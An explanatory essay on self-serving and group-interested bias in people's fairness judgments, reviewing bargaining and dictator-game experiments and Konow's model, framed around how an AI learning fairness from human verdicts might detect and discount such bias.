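# Self-serving and group-interested bias in judgments of fairness, and what an AI learning from them should do about it

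## What a biased judgment of fairness is and how it can be detected

People judging what is fair tend to favour the answer that benefits them, and often they sincerely believe it. Psychologists call this self-serving bias. A judgment of fairness is biased in this way when it shifts towards the answer that benefits the person making it, and the benefit causes the shift rather than any relevant reason. Experiments on the bias go back to the 1970s. Economists and legal scholars became interested later, largely because it helps explain why two sides go through a strike or a trial that costs both more than a settlement would have.

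The bias also matters to anyone who wants an AI system to learn about fairness from people. Suppose a company asks such a system to divide a bonus between its day shift and its night shift, and the system starts by asking the staff. A night worker answers that the night shift should get more. She may think so because night work is harder on people, because she works nights, or both, and she may not know how much each reason contributes. She is a *teacher*, a person whose judgments an AI uses to learn what is fair. Her answer is a *verdict*, a judgment of what is fair in one particular case, and her *stake* is what she or her group would gain or lose if the company followed it. Because her own pay depends on the division, she is a *stakeholder*. A *spectator* judges a division between other people and has no payoff in it.

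Researchers have begun to ask the people affected by AI systems how to judge whether those systems are fair. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) describes a prototype with which members of the public wrote their own fairness criteria, a job that had mostly belonged to experts and regulators. This makes sense because ordinary people's notions of fairness often differ from the experts'. But people affected by a decision have a stake in it. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) cites earlier research in which people saw outcomes that favoured them as fairer, and other research in which people put fairness ahead of their own gain. A stake in the decision is therefore a reason to suspect bias, but not proof of it.

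### Why there is room for bias

A *fairness principle* is a general rule for dividing benefits or burdens. Three common principles are equality, which gives everyone the same share; equity, which makes shares proportional to contributions; and efficiency, which favours the division with the largest total.

Suppose Ana and Ben must divide $100 they earned together. Ana worked 3 hours and Ben worked 7. Ana can put her share into a savings scheme that adds 50 cents to every dollar, but Ben can't use it.

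| Principle | Ana receives | Ben receives | Ana ends with | Ben ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of payments | $50 | $50 | $75 | $50 | $125 |
| Equality of final amounts | $40 | $60 | $60 | $60 | $120 |
| Equity (by hours) | $30 | $70 | $45 | $70 | $115 |
| Efficiency | $100 | $0 | $150 | $0 | $150 |

Equality has two rows because the word does not specify what should be equal. *Arbitrary Fairness in Reward and Punishments* (Evers, O'Donnell and Inbar, 2022) points out the same gap in the common belief that equal efforts deserve equal rewards. Few people would accept the division in the last row, but many would shift it somewhat towards Ana for the sake of efficiency.

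Ben does best under equity. Ana does best under efficiency and next best under an even split of the payments. Each can therefore ask for more by citing a respectable principle, without sounding greedy. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) argue in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* that the bias depends on this kind of ambiguity. If Ana and Ben had worked the same hours and there were no savings scheme, equality and equity would both give them $50 each. Efficiency would not favour any division, since every division would total $100. To get more, Ana would have to ask for a share she could not easily call fair.

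### Learning principles from verdicts

An AI that collects verdicts on particular cases still has to derive general principles from them. One model for this comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who called it *reflective equilibrium*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as adjusting principles and judgments to each other, in the light of argument and theory, until they agree. Suppose a teacher tells the AI that Ben should get $70, and the AI proposes that shares should be proportional to hours worked. The AI then tries another case, in which Ben needed 7 hours only because he is slow, and Ana finished the same amount of work in 3. The teacher now favours an even split, which conflicts with the proposed principle. Either the principle changes, so that shares depend on output instead of hours, or the teacher takes back one of the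 verdicts. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, illustrates the same choice with someone who holds that lying is always wrong and then meets a case where a lie seems acceptable.

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that the training of language models already resembles this back-and-forth, and that developers should let principles change in response to cases more than they now do. The quality of the result depends on the judgments used. Rawls wanted to start from *considered judgments*, those people make when they are informed, calm, confident and not seeking personal gain. If every verdict about Ben's case comes from people in Ben's position, the AI may arrive at a tidy principle that only restates their interest in general terms. It could guard against this by *discounting*, which means giving a verdict less weight because of the judge's stake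 or, in the extreme case, excluding it. Any such policy requires a way to tell whether the stake has influenced the verdict.

### The Messick and Sentis experiment

David Messick and Keith Sentis published the best-known demonstration in 1979. Their questionnaire described two people who had done the same task. One had worked 7 hours and received $25, and the subject had to say how much the other should get for working 10 hours. The subject was the 10-hour worker in one version and the 7-hour worker in the other.

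*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports an experiment in which subjects chose fair pay for someone who had worked ten hours, given that someone who had worked seven hours was paid $25. They named $35.24 on average when the ten hours were their own and $30.29 when the ten hours were another person's. Equal pay would have been $25, and pay proportional to hours would have been $35.71. So subjects came within 50 cents of proportional pay when they had done the longer work, and chose about halfway between equal and proportional pay when they had not. *Blind Spots* (Konow, 2005) describes a version in which students imagined grading exams for a professor. Those in the 7-hour role were more than twice as likely to choose equal pay as those in the 10-hour role.

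The payments were all hypothetical. Even within the scenario, the 7-hour worker's $25 was fixed, so a subject in that role could gain nothing from naming a low figure for the other person except a better comparison. That may be enough of a motive, since Thompson and Loewenstein hold that people often care more about how their outcome compares with someone else's than about its absolute size.

*Group-interested bias* is the same shift towards whatever benefits a group that the judge belongs to or identifies with. In a much-cited 1954 study of group loyalty, Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed Princeton and Dartmouth students a film of a rough football game between the two universities and asked them to note the infractions. Princeton students counted more than twice as many infractions by Dartmouth as by their own team. Dartmouth students counted about the same number by each team, and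 fewer than half as many Dartmouth infractions as the Princeton students did.

### Showing bias without knowing what is fair

Babcock and colleagues define a bias as a pattern of judgment that systematically departs from what a normative rule prescribes. This definition is easy to apply to arithmetic but seems impossible to apply to fairness. Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that any charge of bias presupposes a baseline, and people disagree about the baseline.

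Researchers can detect bias by comparing people's judgments with each other instead of with the truth. They give everyone the same case and assign sides at random, so the side a person gets carries no information about the merits. If people on one side then give systematically higher figures than people on the other, something irrelevant has moved at least one group. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, applies this reasoning to law students who predict the outcome of a case. Because the true probability of a win is a single number, if two predictions differ, at least one must be wrong.

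A little algebra shows why nobody needs to know the right answer. Write each verdict as

*J* = *f* + *b* + *e*

where *f* is the fair amount, *b* is the shift that the role causes, and *e* is everything else about the person, from politics to mood. Random assignment makes the average of *e* the same in both roles, apart from chance variation that shrinks as the groups grow. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives

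average *J* in role A − average *J* in role B = *b* in role A − *b* in role B.

The unknown *f* has dropped out. If the difference is not zero, at least one role has shifted its holders' verdicts.

Random assignment does the most to separate bias from other differences between groups. Konow recounts two surveys that asked the Canadian public and business executives largely the same questions about fair business dealings. The share who called a transaction unfair differed significantly on 82% of the questions, and on every one of those the executives leaned further towards the firm. Some of this gap is probably bias, but executives weren't randomly assigned to their jobs, so other differences may explain part of it. People with a high opinion of business may be more likely to go into it, and executives learn things about costs that customers don't know.

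Even when roles are assigned at random, a difference between the two sides' judgments does not show which side is wrong. This also applies to the $4.95 difference in Messick and Sentis. Spamann notes that only one side may be biased, or that both may err in the same direction, one further than the other. A difference of zero does not rule out bias either, since equal bias in the same direction in both roles would cancel out.

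Some comparisons show no self-serving bias, or even a bias in the other person's favor. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in a 2007 experiment by Herreiner and Puppe, people's divisions did not differ significantly according to whether they were among the recipients. *Favoring my playmate seems fair* (2019) cites a study in which adults tended to let the other person have more, rather than take the larger share themselves or throw some of the resource away to keep the shares equal. An AI that discounted every judgment made by someone with a stake in the outcome would discount these people's judgments for a bias they had not shown.

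A deeper limit is that the argument applies to fairness only if the fair division is the same from every position, as a case's true probability of success is. Much of moral philosophy assumes this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* traces the idea of an impartial point of view from David Hume's "judicious spectator" through Adam Smith to Rawls. But a parent may owe a child things that a stranger does not, and Neuman cites the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who argued that ideals of impartiality can let a dominant group present its own standpoint as universal. These objections have real force when the judge is an actual nurse or tenant, but much less when the judge is a student who was assigned the union's role by lot half an hour ago and has no experience of being in the union to draw on.

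There may also be a range of fair answers rather than a single one. If anything from $30 to $36 would be fair pay for the ten hours, then neither group in the Messick and Sentis experiment was wrong on average. But each group's position still seems to have determined where in the range its average fell, so an AI that heard from only one group would learn a rule that favors that group.

### Selfishness, strategy and different information

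Open selfishness, where a person knows what is fair and takes more, is the clearest example of behaviour that resembles biased judgment but isn't. Economists study it with the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger. In a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, which Konow reanalyses, players kept 77.8% of a real $5 on average. When the $5 was imaginary, players said they would keep 61.7%. Neither the player nor the stranger has done anything to earn the money, and Konow concludes from many studies that people in this situation consider an even split fair. Most of what these players took beyond half therefore reflects selfishness, and their idea of fairness may have been sound.

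The two are easy to confuse in practice. In 1974 Van Avermaet had subjects fill in questionnaires, gave them $7, and asked them to take their share and post the rest to another participant. Subjects who had worked longer and completed more questionnaires than the other person kept $4.68. When the other person had done more on both counts, subjects kept $3.33, only 17 cents less than half. This asymmetry, found with real money, resembles the Messick and Sentis result. But as Thompson and Loewenstein point out, nobody had told the subjects to take a fair share, so some may simply have wanted the money.

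One remedy is to ask people for the judgment before they know which of the affected positions will be theirs, a small version of Rawls's *veil of ignorance*. In *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest. An Experiment on Redistributive Behavior*, subjects said how they would pay three people who had decoded one, two and four sheets of text, before learning how many sheets they would decode themselves. Of 72 subjects, 42 chose pay in proportion to the sheets. If one of those 42 later claimed more than a proportional share, it would be hard to attribute the claim to a different idea of fairness.

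Strategic overstatement is a separate case, in which a person claims more than she believes is fair in order to get more. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had pairs of players bargain over 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of a prize. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. When both knew this, the $20 player argued for 50 tickets each, while the $5 player argued for 80, which would have given both an expected $4. Each player may have believed their own argument, but a player who believed neither would have made the same one, so the bargaining alone cannot distinguish bias from strategic overstatement.

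Thompson and Loewenstein asked for judgments of fairness in private and attached no reward to them. They assigned 42 business students to the union or management side of a wage dispute and, before any bargaining, asked each to write down a wage that a neutral third party would consider fair. The other side would not see the figure, and it would not affect the student's grade. Students in the union role wrote $10.61 on average, and those in the management role wrote $10.46. At the stakes in the exercise, the 15-cent difference was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. Some students may have been rehearsing the position they planned to argue, though they had little reason to do so in a private answer.

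The same experiment also controls for honest disagreement that comes from different information. A worker who knows how dangerous a machine is and an owner who knows how thin the margins are can disagree about what is fair without either being biased, and their judgments should converge once they share what they know. Thompson and Loewenstein's students had no such information to share, because both sides had read the same five pages. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) traces the bias to selective evaluation of information, in which people use the same facts differently. This still counts as bias because people's stakes in the outcome determine how they select among the facts.

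An AI that interviews real workers and owners has none of these controls. The workers and owners were not assigned their roles at random, each group knows things the other does not, and both have a reason to exaggerate if their answers will affect pay.

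## How an assigned role changes what people think is fair in a dispute

A series of experiments about a road accident assigned roles at random, gave both sides the same information, collected answers privately and paid for accuracy. The first three conditions are hard to arrange outside a laboratory. The series began with *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), in which George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff, Colin Camerer and Linda Babcock asked why any lawsuit goes to trial. An estimated 95% of civil disputes are settled. A trial leaves the two sides with less money in total than a settlement would, so the other 5% are hard to explain if both sides want only money and see the case the same way.

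### The motorcycle accident case

In the case, which came from Texas, a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), who reused the case file in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, describe it as legally simple but factually ambiguous. No witness saw the collision itself, at an intersection with poor sight lines. The driver admitted to drinking earlier in the day, but the evidence conflicted on whether he was impaired. The motorcyclist may have entered the intersection carelessly, and he would recover nothing if his negligence exceeded the driver's. His claim for pain and suffering also looked high compared with the medical evidence.

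The researchers gave 80 undergraduates and 80 law students the same 27 pages of material and randomly assigned each one to be plaintiff or defendant. They told the students that a judge had read the same pages and decided on an award, which would apply to any pair that failed to settle. The "judge" was an expert in civil litigation, but this doesn't affect the result because the experiment compares the two sides with each other, not with the award. Before bargaining, each student wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and a best guess at the judge's award, neither of which the other side would see.

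The pairs bargained over small amounts of real money. The defendant started with $10 and lost $1 for every $10,000 that went to the plaintiff, so a $40,000 settlement cost the defendant $4. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure the same team used in 1995. Each pair had six five-minute periods, and both sides submitted a bid in each one. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. Otherwise, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and the bargaining continued. If a pair never settled, the judge's award of $30,560 applied, and each side had by then lost $25,000 in fees.

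McAdams (1998), a survey of experiments on law and economics, reports the gaps from the 1993 experiment. On average, plaintiffs named a fair settlement $17,709 higher than defendants did, and their guesses at the award were $14,527 higher than defendants' guesses. Both gaps are large for a case worth $30,560. The law students were no less biased than the undergraduates.

The students had a reason to guess honestly, because the experimenters paid for accuracy. A student whose guess came within $5,000 of the award earned an extra $1. That bonus was small, but it equaled what a student could gain by moving the settlement $10,000. A slanted guess couldn't help in the bargaining, since the other side never saw it, and it could lose the student the bonus. If plaintiffs and defendants had privately agreed about the case and exaggerated only to bargain, their guesses should have been about the same.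 The guesses differed, so the role had probably changed what the students believed.

Nobody can pay people for accurate judgments of fairness in this way, because there is no recorded correct answer to check them against. Guessing the award is a substitute that relies on the same evidence and can be checked. An AI could likewise ask each of the people it learns from to predict something checkable about a case as well as to judge it.

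Larger payments do not seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner in which students played prosecutor or defence counsel in a simulated criminal case. An offer of €100 for correctly predicting the court's ruling did not make the two sides' predictions converge.

However, an assigned role can affect people's judgments of fairness more than their predictions. Stark and Milyavsky gave the accident file to 468 law students, who acted as lawyers for one side, and offered prizes of up to $100 for the closest guesses at the award. They raised all the sums in the case by half to allow for inflation. Among students who received no help in reducing their bias, the two sides' guesses differed by $8,172, a gap that could be due to chance. Their ideas of a fair settlement differed by $16,351, a gap that was almost certainly not due to chance.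 Relative to the spread of answers, the gap in judgments of fairness was about as large as in 1993, but the gap in predictions was much smaller.

One likely reason is the wording. The earlier experiments had asked for a fair amount as a neutral third party would see it, while Stark and Milyavsky asked what the student personally considered fair, irrespective of the judge's award. A law student can expect a judge to award $45,000 and still think the client deserves $60,000. Some students may also have raised or lowered the fair amount to suit their side, because they expected to negotiate later on the basis of their figures and only the predictions could win a prize. Either way, an AI could not assume that a teacher who predicts accurately also judges impartially.

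The same role also shifted some students more than others. The gap was wider among those with a high *need for closure*, a preference for a definite answer over ambiguity. An AI that applied one fixed discount to everyone on the plaintiff's side would correct some of them too much and others too little.

### Why the two sides fail to settle

Economists already had an explanation of trials that did not involve bias. George Priest and Benjamin Klein proposed that each side estimates the likely award with some random error. Suppose the plaintiff expects to win *P*, the defendant expects to lose *D*, and a trial would cost each of them *c*. The plaintiff should accept anything above *P* − *c*, and the defendant should pay anything below *D* + *c*. A settlement that suits both exists whenever

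*P* − *D* < 2*c*.

On this account, a case goes to trial when the plaintiff happens to be much more optimistic than the defendant. Better information should make that rarer, and higher costs should make settlement more common.

The accident experiment conflicts with this account in two ways. Each side's guesses erred in its own favour rather than at random, and varying the legal costs did not significantly change the settlement rate. McAdams adds that the gap between the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement predicted failure to settle slightly better than the gap between their guesses at the award. Loewenstein and his colleagues concluded that people judge fairness by the merits of the case, without regard to what a delay will cost, and resist a settlement that seems unfair to them.

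Babcock and colleagues later ran the case again, mainly to test whether listing the weaknesses of one's own case reduces the bias. They also recorded how far apart the two sides' guesses were in each pair, and this data supports the same conclusion. In the 39 pairs that settled, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by $6,562 on average. In the 10 pairs that did not, the average difference was $41,800, which is still less than the $50,000 in combined fees that a pair could avoid by settling immediately. So a pair with that average gap failed to agree even though some settlement would have left both sides better off by their own biased forecasts.

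### Learning the role before or after reading the file

A link between wide gaps and failed bargaining does not prove that the bias causes the failure, because a combative student might both write down an extreme figure and bargain hard. To rule this out, the same four researchers varied when students learned their role (*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, 1995).

| | Role before reading | Role after reading |
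|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Role, file, two private figures, bargaining | File, two private figures, role, bargaining |
| Plaintiffs' and defendants' figures differ | Yes | No |
| Pairs that settled | 72% | 94% |

As expected, the right-hand column shows no gap, since those students wrote their figures before they knew which side they would be on. The settlement rates are more informative. When students knew their role before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with only 6% when they learned it afterwards. Greed or tactics should have caused about as many failures in both groups, because once the bargaining began, all the students knew their role, faced the same fees and had the same reason to hold out for more money. Autor notes that the timing of the role no longer seems to matter once the analysis accounts for differences in perception. This is what one would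 expect if the timing affects settlement by changing how people see the case.

The researchers favour selective reading as the explanation. A student who knows she is the plaintiff may treat the driver's drinking as decisive and the poor sight lines as a detail, while the defendant does the opposite. A student who reads without a role forms a more balanced view, which is hard to shift afterwards. Giving both sides more information about a dispute may therefore make them less likely to settle it.

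But students who learned their role late had read the file without knowing their role and had also committed themselves to a figure in writing, and either could have kept their views moderate. Paese and Yonker (2001), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Egocentric Fairness Judgments in Negotiation*, point out that the earlier experiments could not show how much of the bias came from selective encoding, the tendency to take in favourable facts more readily than unfavourable ones. They found that some bias occurs even when selective encoding is impossible. People can therefore read a case impartially and still judge it in their own favour once they have a stake in it.

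An AI could copy the 1995 design by describing a case to its teachers before revealing which position is theirs. This should reduce the bias but not remove it, and it works only for cases that are new to the teachers. The night worker who wants a larger bonus for her shift has known her role for years, and she already had a stake in night work when she learned much of what she knows about it.

### Strikes and teachers' pay

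In the wage dispute of Thompson and Loewenstein, the two sides' private ideas of a fair wage differed by only 15 cents an hour on average, and the bargaining that followed shows what such a difference can cost. The 21 pairs exchanged written offers, with each exchange counting as one day. If they had not agreed after two days, a strike began, and strikes lasted 7.4 days on average. The length of the strike was related to the disagreement about fairness:

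strike days = 5.4 + 13.6 × (union's fair wage − management's fair wage, in dollars).

Each extra 10 cents of disagreement was associated with about 1.4 more days of strike. This disagreement accounted for about a quarter of the variation in strike length.

A strike of *D* days cost the union $50,000 × *D* + $5,000 × *D*² and cost management $100,000 × *D* + $15,000 × *D*². A seven-day strike, roughly the average length, cost the union $595,000, about as much as the 15 cents were worth to it. It cost management $1,435,000, nearly twice what the 15 cents were worth to management.

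Thompson and Loewenstein ran a second experiment with 180 people, who bargained in pairs as a teachers' union and a school board over a salary between $24,000 and $26,000. Some pairs also received background on the previous year, such as larger classes and new tuition benefits for teachers. A separate group of 28 readers had rated this material as favouring neither side. Even so, participants playing the union named a higher fair salary if they had read it, $25,273 on average compared with $25,122 for those who had not. The figure named by those playing the board did not differ significantly. Pairs with the background were also less likely to settle on the obvious midpoint of $25,000 (22% did, compared with 43% of pairs without it). Their strikes did not last longer, though, so the experiment is better evidence that information increases the bias than that it prolongs disputes.

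The timing of the verdicts also mattered. In half the pairs, people said what was fair before bargaining, and the two members' figures differed by $355 on average. In the other half, they said so afterwards, and the average difference was $170. Only the earlier verdicts predicted how long the strike would last. People seem to enter a dispute with biased verdicts that bargaining partly corrects, so the period before a negotiation is a bad time to collect verdicts.

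After the bargaining, participants listed the facts they remembered from the background material. On average, they recalled 4.2 facts for their own side and 3.5 for the other, and board members with more one-sided memories named lower salaries as fair. However, participants did not favour their own side when they rated how important the facts were. In the accident experiments, students remembered more arguments for their own side and also expected a judge to find those arguments stronger. The results may differ because Thompson and Loewenstein's participants rated only the facts they had recalled, so they might not have rated facts they had dismissed while reading. In the 1995 accident experiment, students rated a fixed list of 16 arguments, eight for each side.

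Professional negotiators show a similar pattern. In Pennsylvania, teachers' unions and school boards argue about pay partly by pointing to comparable districts. For *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (1996), Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein asked both sides which districts they considered comparable. Teachers earned more in the districts the unions named than in those the boards named. Strikes were more common where the difference between the two lists was larger.

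This is weaker evidence of bias than the experiments provide because, as Autor notes, nobody assigned the negotiators to their sides at random, their answers may have been strategic, and some third factor may be involved. A district with a long history of bad relations, for example, might have both more strikes and less agreement about anything. But the study shows a way for bias to enter that the laboratory cases leave out. A list of comparable districts looks like factual information and contains no verdict. An AI that discounted the union's opinion on fair pay but accepted its list as neutral evidence would still let the union's stake influence its judgment.

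### A replication with a much smaller effect

For years, the claim that bargaining fails more often when people read a case file already knowing their role rested on the 1995 experiment. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated it in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they learned their roles before reading the file, but the effect was much smaller than the original 22 percentage points. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival models account for the new data, shifted most of the credibility to a null model, in which the timing of the role makes no difference. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful.

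This need not be a contradiction. Suppose one model predicts a difference of 22 points, the null model predicts none, and the new experiment finds a difference of 5. The null model is closer, even if the true effect is 5 points. Hippel and Hoeppner attribute the result to the small size of their effect. The analysis is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as the original one, but much weaker evidence against a small one. Anyone designing an AI around these experiments can rely on the direction of the 1995 result but should expect a much smaller effect on settlement.

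The replication casts less doubt on the claim that roles shift verdicts, because the 1993 experiment, Thompson and Loewenstein's two experiments, and Stark and Milyavsky's large sample also support it. None of these depends on the 1995 settlement rates.

Hippel and Hoeppner also examined why learning their role early makes people less willing to settle. They estimate that the whole effect arises because people give more weight to the legal arguments for their own side. This supports the original explanation, though it is hard to be sure of such a causal chain. In the 1995 experiment, for example, students rated the arguments only after bargaining, when a frustrating negotiation could already have hardened their views.

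### Strategy or sincere belief

The economists Todd Kaplan and Bradley Ruffle have questioned whether much of this evidence shows bias. The disagreement appeared in *Correspondence* (Kaplan, Ruffle and colleagues, 1998), an exchange of letters that followed Babcock and Loewenstein's review of the field. According to *Context and self-serving bias in equity choices* (Schilizzi and Iftekhar, 2015), both sides accepted that self-serving bias extends beyond fairness but disagreed about whether it is purely strategic or also cognitive, meaning that people's beliefs really change.

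How an AI should question its teachers depends partly on whether they overstate their case on purpose. If they do, the AI could ask for answers that cannot influence the outcome, or reward accuracy where it can check, and the overstatement should largely disappear. Neither measure would help much with a teacher who sincerely believes her biased verdict.

Kaplan and Ruffle (2004), in *The Self-Serving Biases and Beliefs about Rationality*, argue that most earlier experiments had confused self-serving bias with strategic behaviour, which they call a Haman effect. In the Book of Esther, the king asks his minister Haman how to reward a man he wishes to honour. Haman, assuming the king means him, proposes royal robes and a parade through the city. His answer reflects what he hopes to receive, so nobody could infer from it what he considers a fitting reward. Kaplan and Ruffle designed an experiment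 that removed this incentive to answer strategically and found very limited support for the bias.

Kaplan and Ruffle's experiment measured beliefs about how rational other people are, rather than judgments of fairness. It shows that the bias does not appear everywhere, but it gives little reason to doubt the result in the accident case. They suggest that it may help to distinguish biases that serve a person from biases that defeat her own purposes. The plaintiff's inflated forecast in the accident case seems to be the second kind, since it can make her lose the accuracy bonus and make an expensive delay more likely.

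Several other findings fit the strategic view. The verdicts in the accident case were unpaid, and the students gave them shortly before a negotiation in which a high or low figure would be useful. In Stark and Milyavsky's experiment, the gap was about twice as large for the unpaid verdicts as for the predictions that could win a prize. The Pennsylvania negotiators had a public position to defend on the subject they were asked about.

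The strategic view is less able to explain the paid predictions. The other side never saw them, so exaggeration had no purpose, yet they were biased in the original experiments and again in Engel and Glöckner's experiment with €100 at stake. The strategic view also fails to explain why students who learned their role late settled more often, since they had the same bargaining incentives as everyone else. This second objection is somewhat weaker now that the replication has found a much smaller effect.

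Some evidence for sincere belief comes from outside the accident case. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study by Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin of first-year law students in a moot court competition. The students argued randomly assigned sides of a closely balanced appeal, and on average each side came to believe that the merits favoured it. In-Mind's *Fairness Judgments* argues that people favour themselves automatically and are often unaware of it. It cites preliminary evidence from an experiment by Ham and Van den Bos, who measured people's reaction times after they read about unfair pay, either their own or a stranger's. These findings are hard to reconcile with a purely strategic bias. The unpaid verdicts may still contain some deliberate exaggeration, but the experiments do not show how much.

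## How people come to favour the fairness principle that pays them

When several principles are defensible, as they were for Ana and Ben, a person who cares about fairness can still come to believe in the one that pays her best. Suppose Cleo and Dan answer quiz questions for a joint pot. Cleo gets 20 right at $1 each. Dan gets only 10 right, but a coin toss gave him a rate of $4 each. They have $60 to divide.

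| Principle | Cleo receives | Dan receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (egalitarian) | $30 | $30 |
| In proportion to correct answers (meritocratic) | $40 | $20 |
| In proportion to money brought in (libertarian) | $20 | $40 |

The meritocratic and libertarian rules are both versions of equity, because a contribution can mean the work a person did or the money it brought in. People will probably prefer whichever meaning gives them the larger share.

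### Konow's model

Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, models this as a conflict inside one person who has to divide money between himself and someone else. He wants the money. He also feels uncomfortable if he takes more than he believes is fair, a case of what psychologists call *cognitive dissonance*, the unpleasant tension between inconsistent desires or beliefs. He can relieve the discomfort by taking less, or by coming to believe that a larger share is fair. But bending the belief has a cost of its own, since he has to find arguments for it and may dislike rationalising. His overall satisfaction is

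*u* = *v*(*y*) − *d*(*y* − *φ*, *α*) − *c*(*φ* − *η*, *β*)

where

- *y* is the amount he takes;
- *φ* is the amount he believes it is fair for him to take;
- *η* is his entitlement, the amount he would honestly consider fair if he had no stake;
- *v*(*y*) is his satisfaction from the money, which rises with *y*, though by less for each extra dollar;
- *d* is the discomfort of taking an amount other than *φ*, and *α* is his sensitivity to it, from 0 to 1;
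- *c* is the cost of holding a belief other than *η*, and *β*, also from 0 to 1, sets how high that cost is.

Both *d* and *c* are zero when there is no gap, and they rise ever faster as the gap widens. The person settles on the *y* and *φ* that together maximise *u*, though not necessarily consciously.

Here is a case with invented numbers. The pot is $100 and his entitlement is $50. Let

*u* = (3*y* − *y*²/80) − (*y* − *φ*)²/40 − (*φ* − 50)²/20.

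| He takes | He believes fair | Satisfaction from money | Discomfort | Cost of self-deception | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | 118.75 | 0 | 0 | 118.75 |
| $100 | $50 | 175 | 62.5 | 0 | 112.5 |
| $100 | $100 | 175 | 0 | 125 | 50 |
| $80 | $50 | 160 | 22.5 | 0 | 137.5 |
| $80 | $60 | 160 | 10 | 5 | 145 |

The combination in the last row is the best he can do. Taking one more dollar would add about 1 unit of satisfaction (3 − 80/40) and about 1 unit of discomfort ((80 − 60)/20), so he gains nothing. Raising his belief by a dollar would remove 1 unit of discomfort but add 1 unit of strain from self-deception ((60 − 50)/10), so he gains nothing from that either. He takes $30 more than his entitlement. He would sincerely defend $10 of that, and he knows that the other $20 is unfair.

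The model therefore predicts a limited bias. The first small step away from the honest belief is easy and brings real relief, so most people with a stake should take it. Each further step is harder than the last, and the belief stops moving when the difficulty of another step would offset the relief it brings. The belief always stays between the entitlement and what the person actually takes.

The extreme values of *α* and *β* describe familiar types of people. Someone who cannot deceive himself at all (*β* = 1) but can tolerate some discomfort is simply selfish, because he knows what is fair and takes more. Someone who cannot bear to take more than he believes fair (*α* = 1) but can bend that belief will take too much and think it fair. Someone who can neither deceive himself nor take more than he believes fair (*α* = *β* = 1) takes exactly what he is entitled to.

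Between the extremes, greater sensitivity to unfairness can make a person's view of what is fair more biased in the model. Suppose the man in the example becomes twice as sensitive to unfairness, so that his discomfort is (*y* − *φ*)²/20. He now takes about $73 instead of $80, but he believes that about $62 is fair instead of $60. Because unfairness bothers him more, he has more reason to persuade himself that he isn't being unfair. If this is right, an AI should not treat a teacher's evident conscientiousness as a sign that her verdicts are free of bias.

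### The letter-stuffing experiment

To test the model, Konow had to observe separately what people take, what they believe is fair, and what they would consider fair without a stake. The 360 participants were mostly students at Loyola Marymount University. Pairs in separate rooms folded fundraising letters and put them into envelopes, and each letter earned money for the pair's joint account. A dictator then divided the account.

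In one version, every letter earned 50 cents and people completed as many as they could in five minutes, so any difference in earnings came from their own work. In the other version, everyone completed ten letters, but one member of each pair earned 55 to 75 cents a letter and the other 25 to 45 cents. Each of these pairs had $10 to divide. Participants read in the instructions that the difference in rates was arbitrary and did not reflect the quality or quantity of anyone's work.

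Some of the dictators were spectators, who received a fixed fee and divided the earnings of two other people. Their divisions show the entitlement, *η*. Other dictators divided the money between themselves and a partner. In the version with arbitrary rates, these dictators always had the higher rate, which gave them a pretext for taking more. After they had divided the money and explained their choice on a questionnaire, Konow surprised them with a second task. For another $3, they divided the earnings of two strangers, one with the dictator's own high rate and the other with the partner's low rate.

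A dictator who had merely been greedy in the first round had no reason to favour anyone in the second, but one who had come to believe that whoever had the higher rate deserved more would favour the high-rate stranger. Konow therefore uses the second division to measure *φ*.

| Who divided the money | Why earnings differed | Fair share by work done | Share allocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectator | Work | 49.1% | 49.4% |
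| Dictator with a stake | Work | 51.6% | 64.4% |
| Spectator | Arbitrary rate | 50% | 50.8% |
| Dictator with a stake | Arbitrary rate | 50% | 59.2% |
| The same dictator, for two strangers | Arbitrary rate | 50% | 55.8% |

The table shows the dictator's share where the dictator had a stake, and the high-rate stranger's share in the last row. The spectators rewarded work and ignored the arbitrary rates. Of the 24 spectators who saw arbitrary rates, 21 divided the money exactly evenly. Dictators with a stake took more than the spectators' standard allowed, and later gave the high-rate stranger significantly more than the spectators had given.

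The averages combine dictators who behaved very differently. Of the 36 who made both divisions, 31 behaved in ways that fit the model. Fourteen were fair both times. Five took too much for themselves and then divided the strangers' money evenly, as a selfish person with an undistorted sense of fairness would. Nine gave the high-rate stranger the same inflated share they had taken themselves, and three gave the stranger a smaller but still inflated share. For each of the 17 unfair dictators, Konow calculated how much of their own excess they also granted to the stranger, and the average was 57%. One dictator wrote of having believed "that I was getting more money for a reason".

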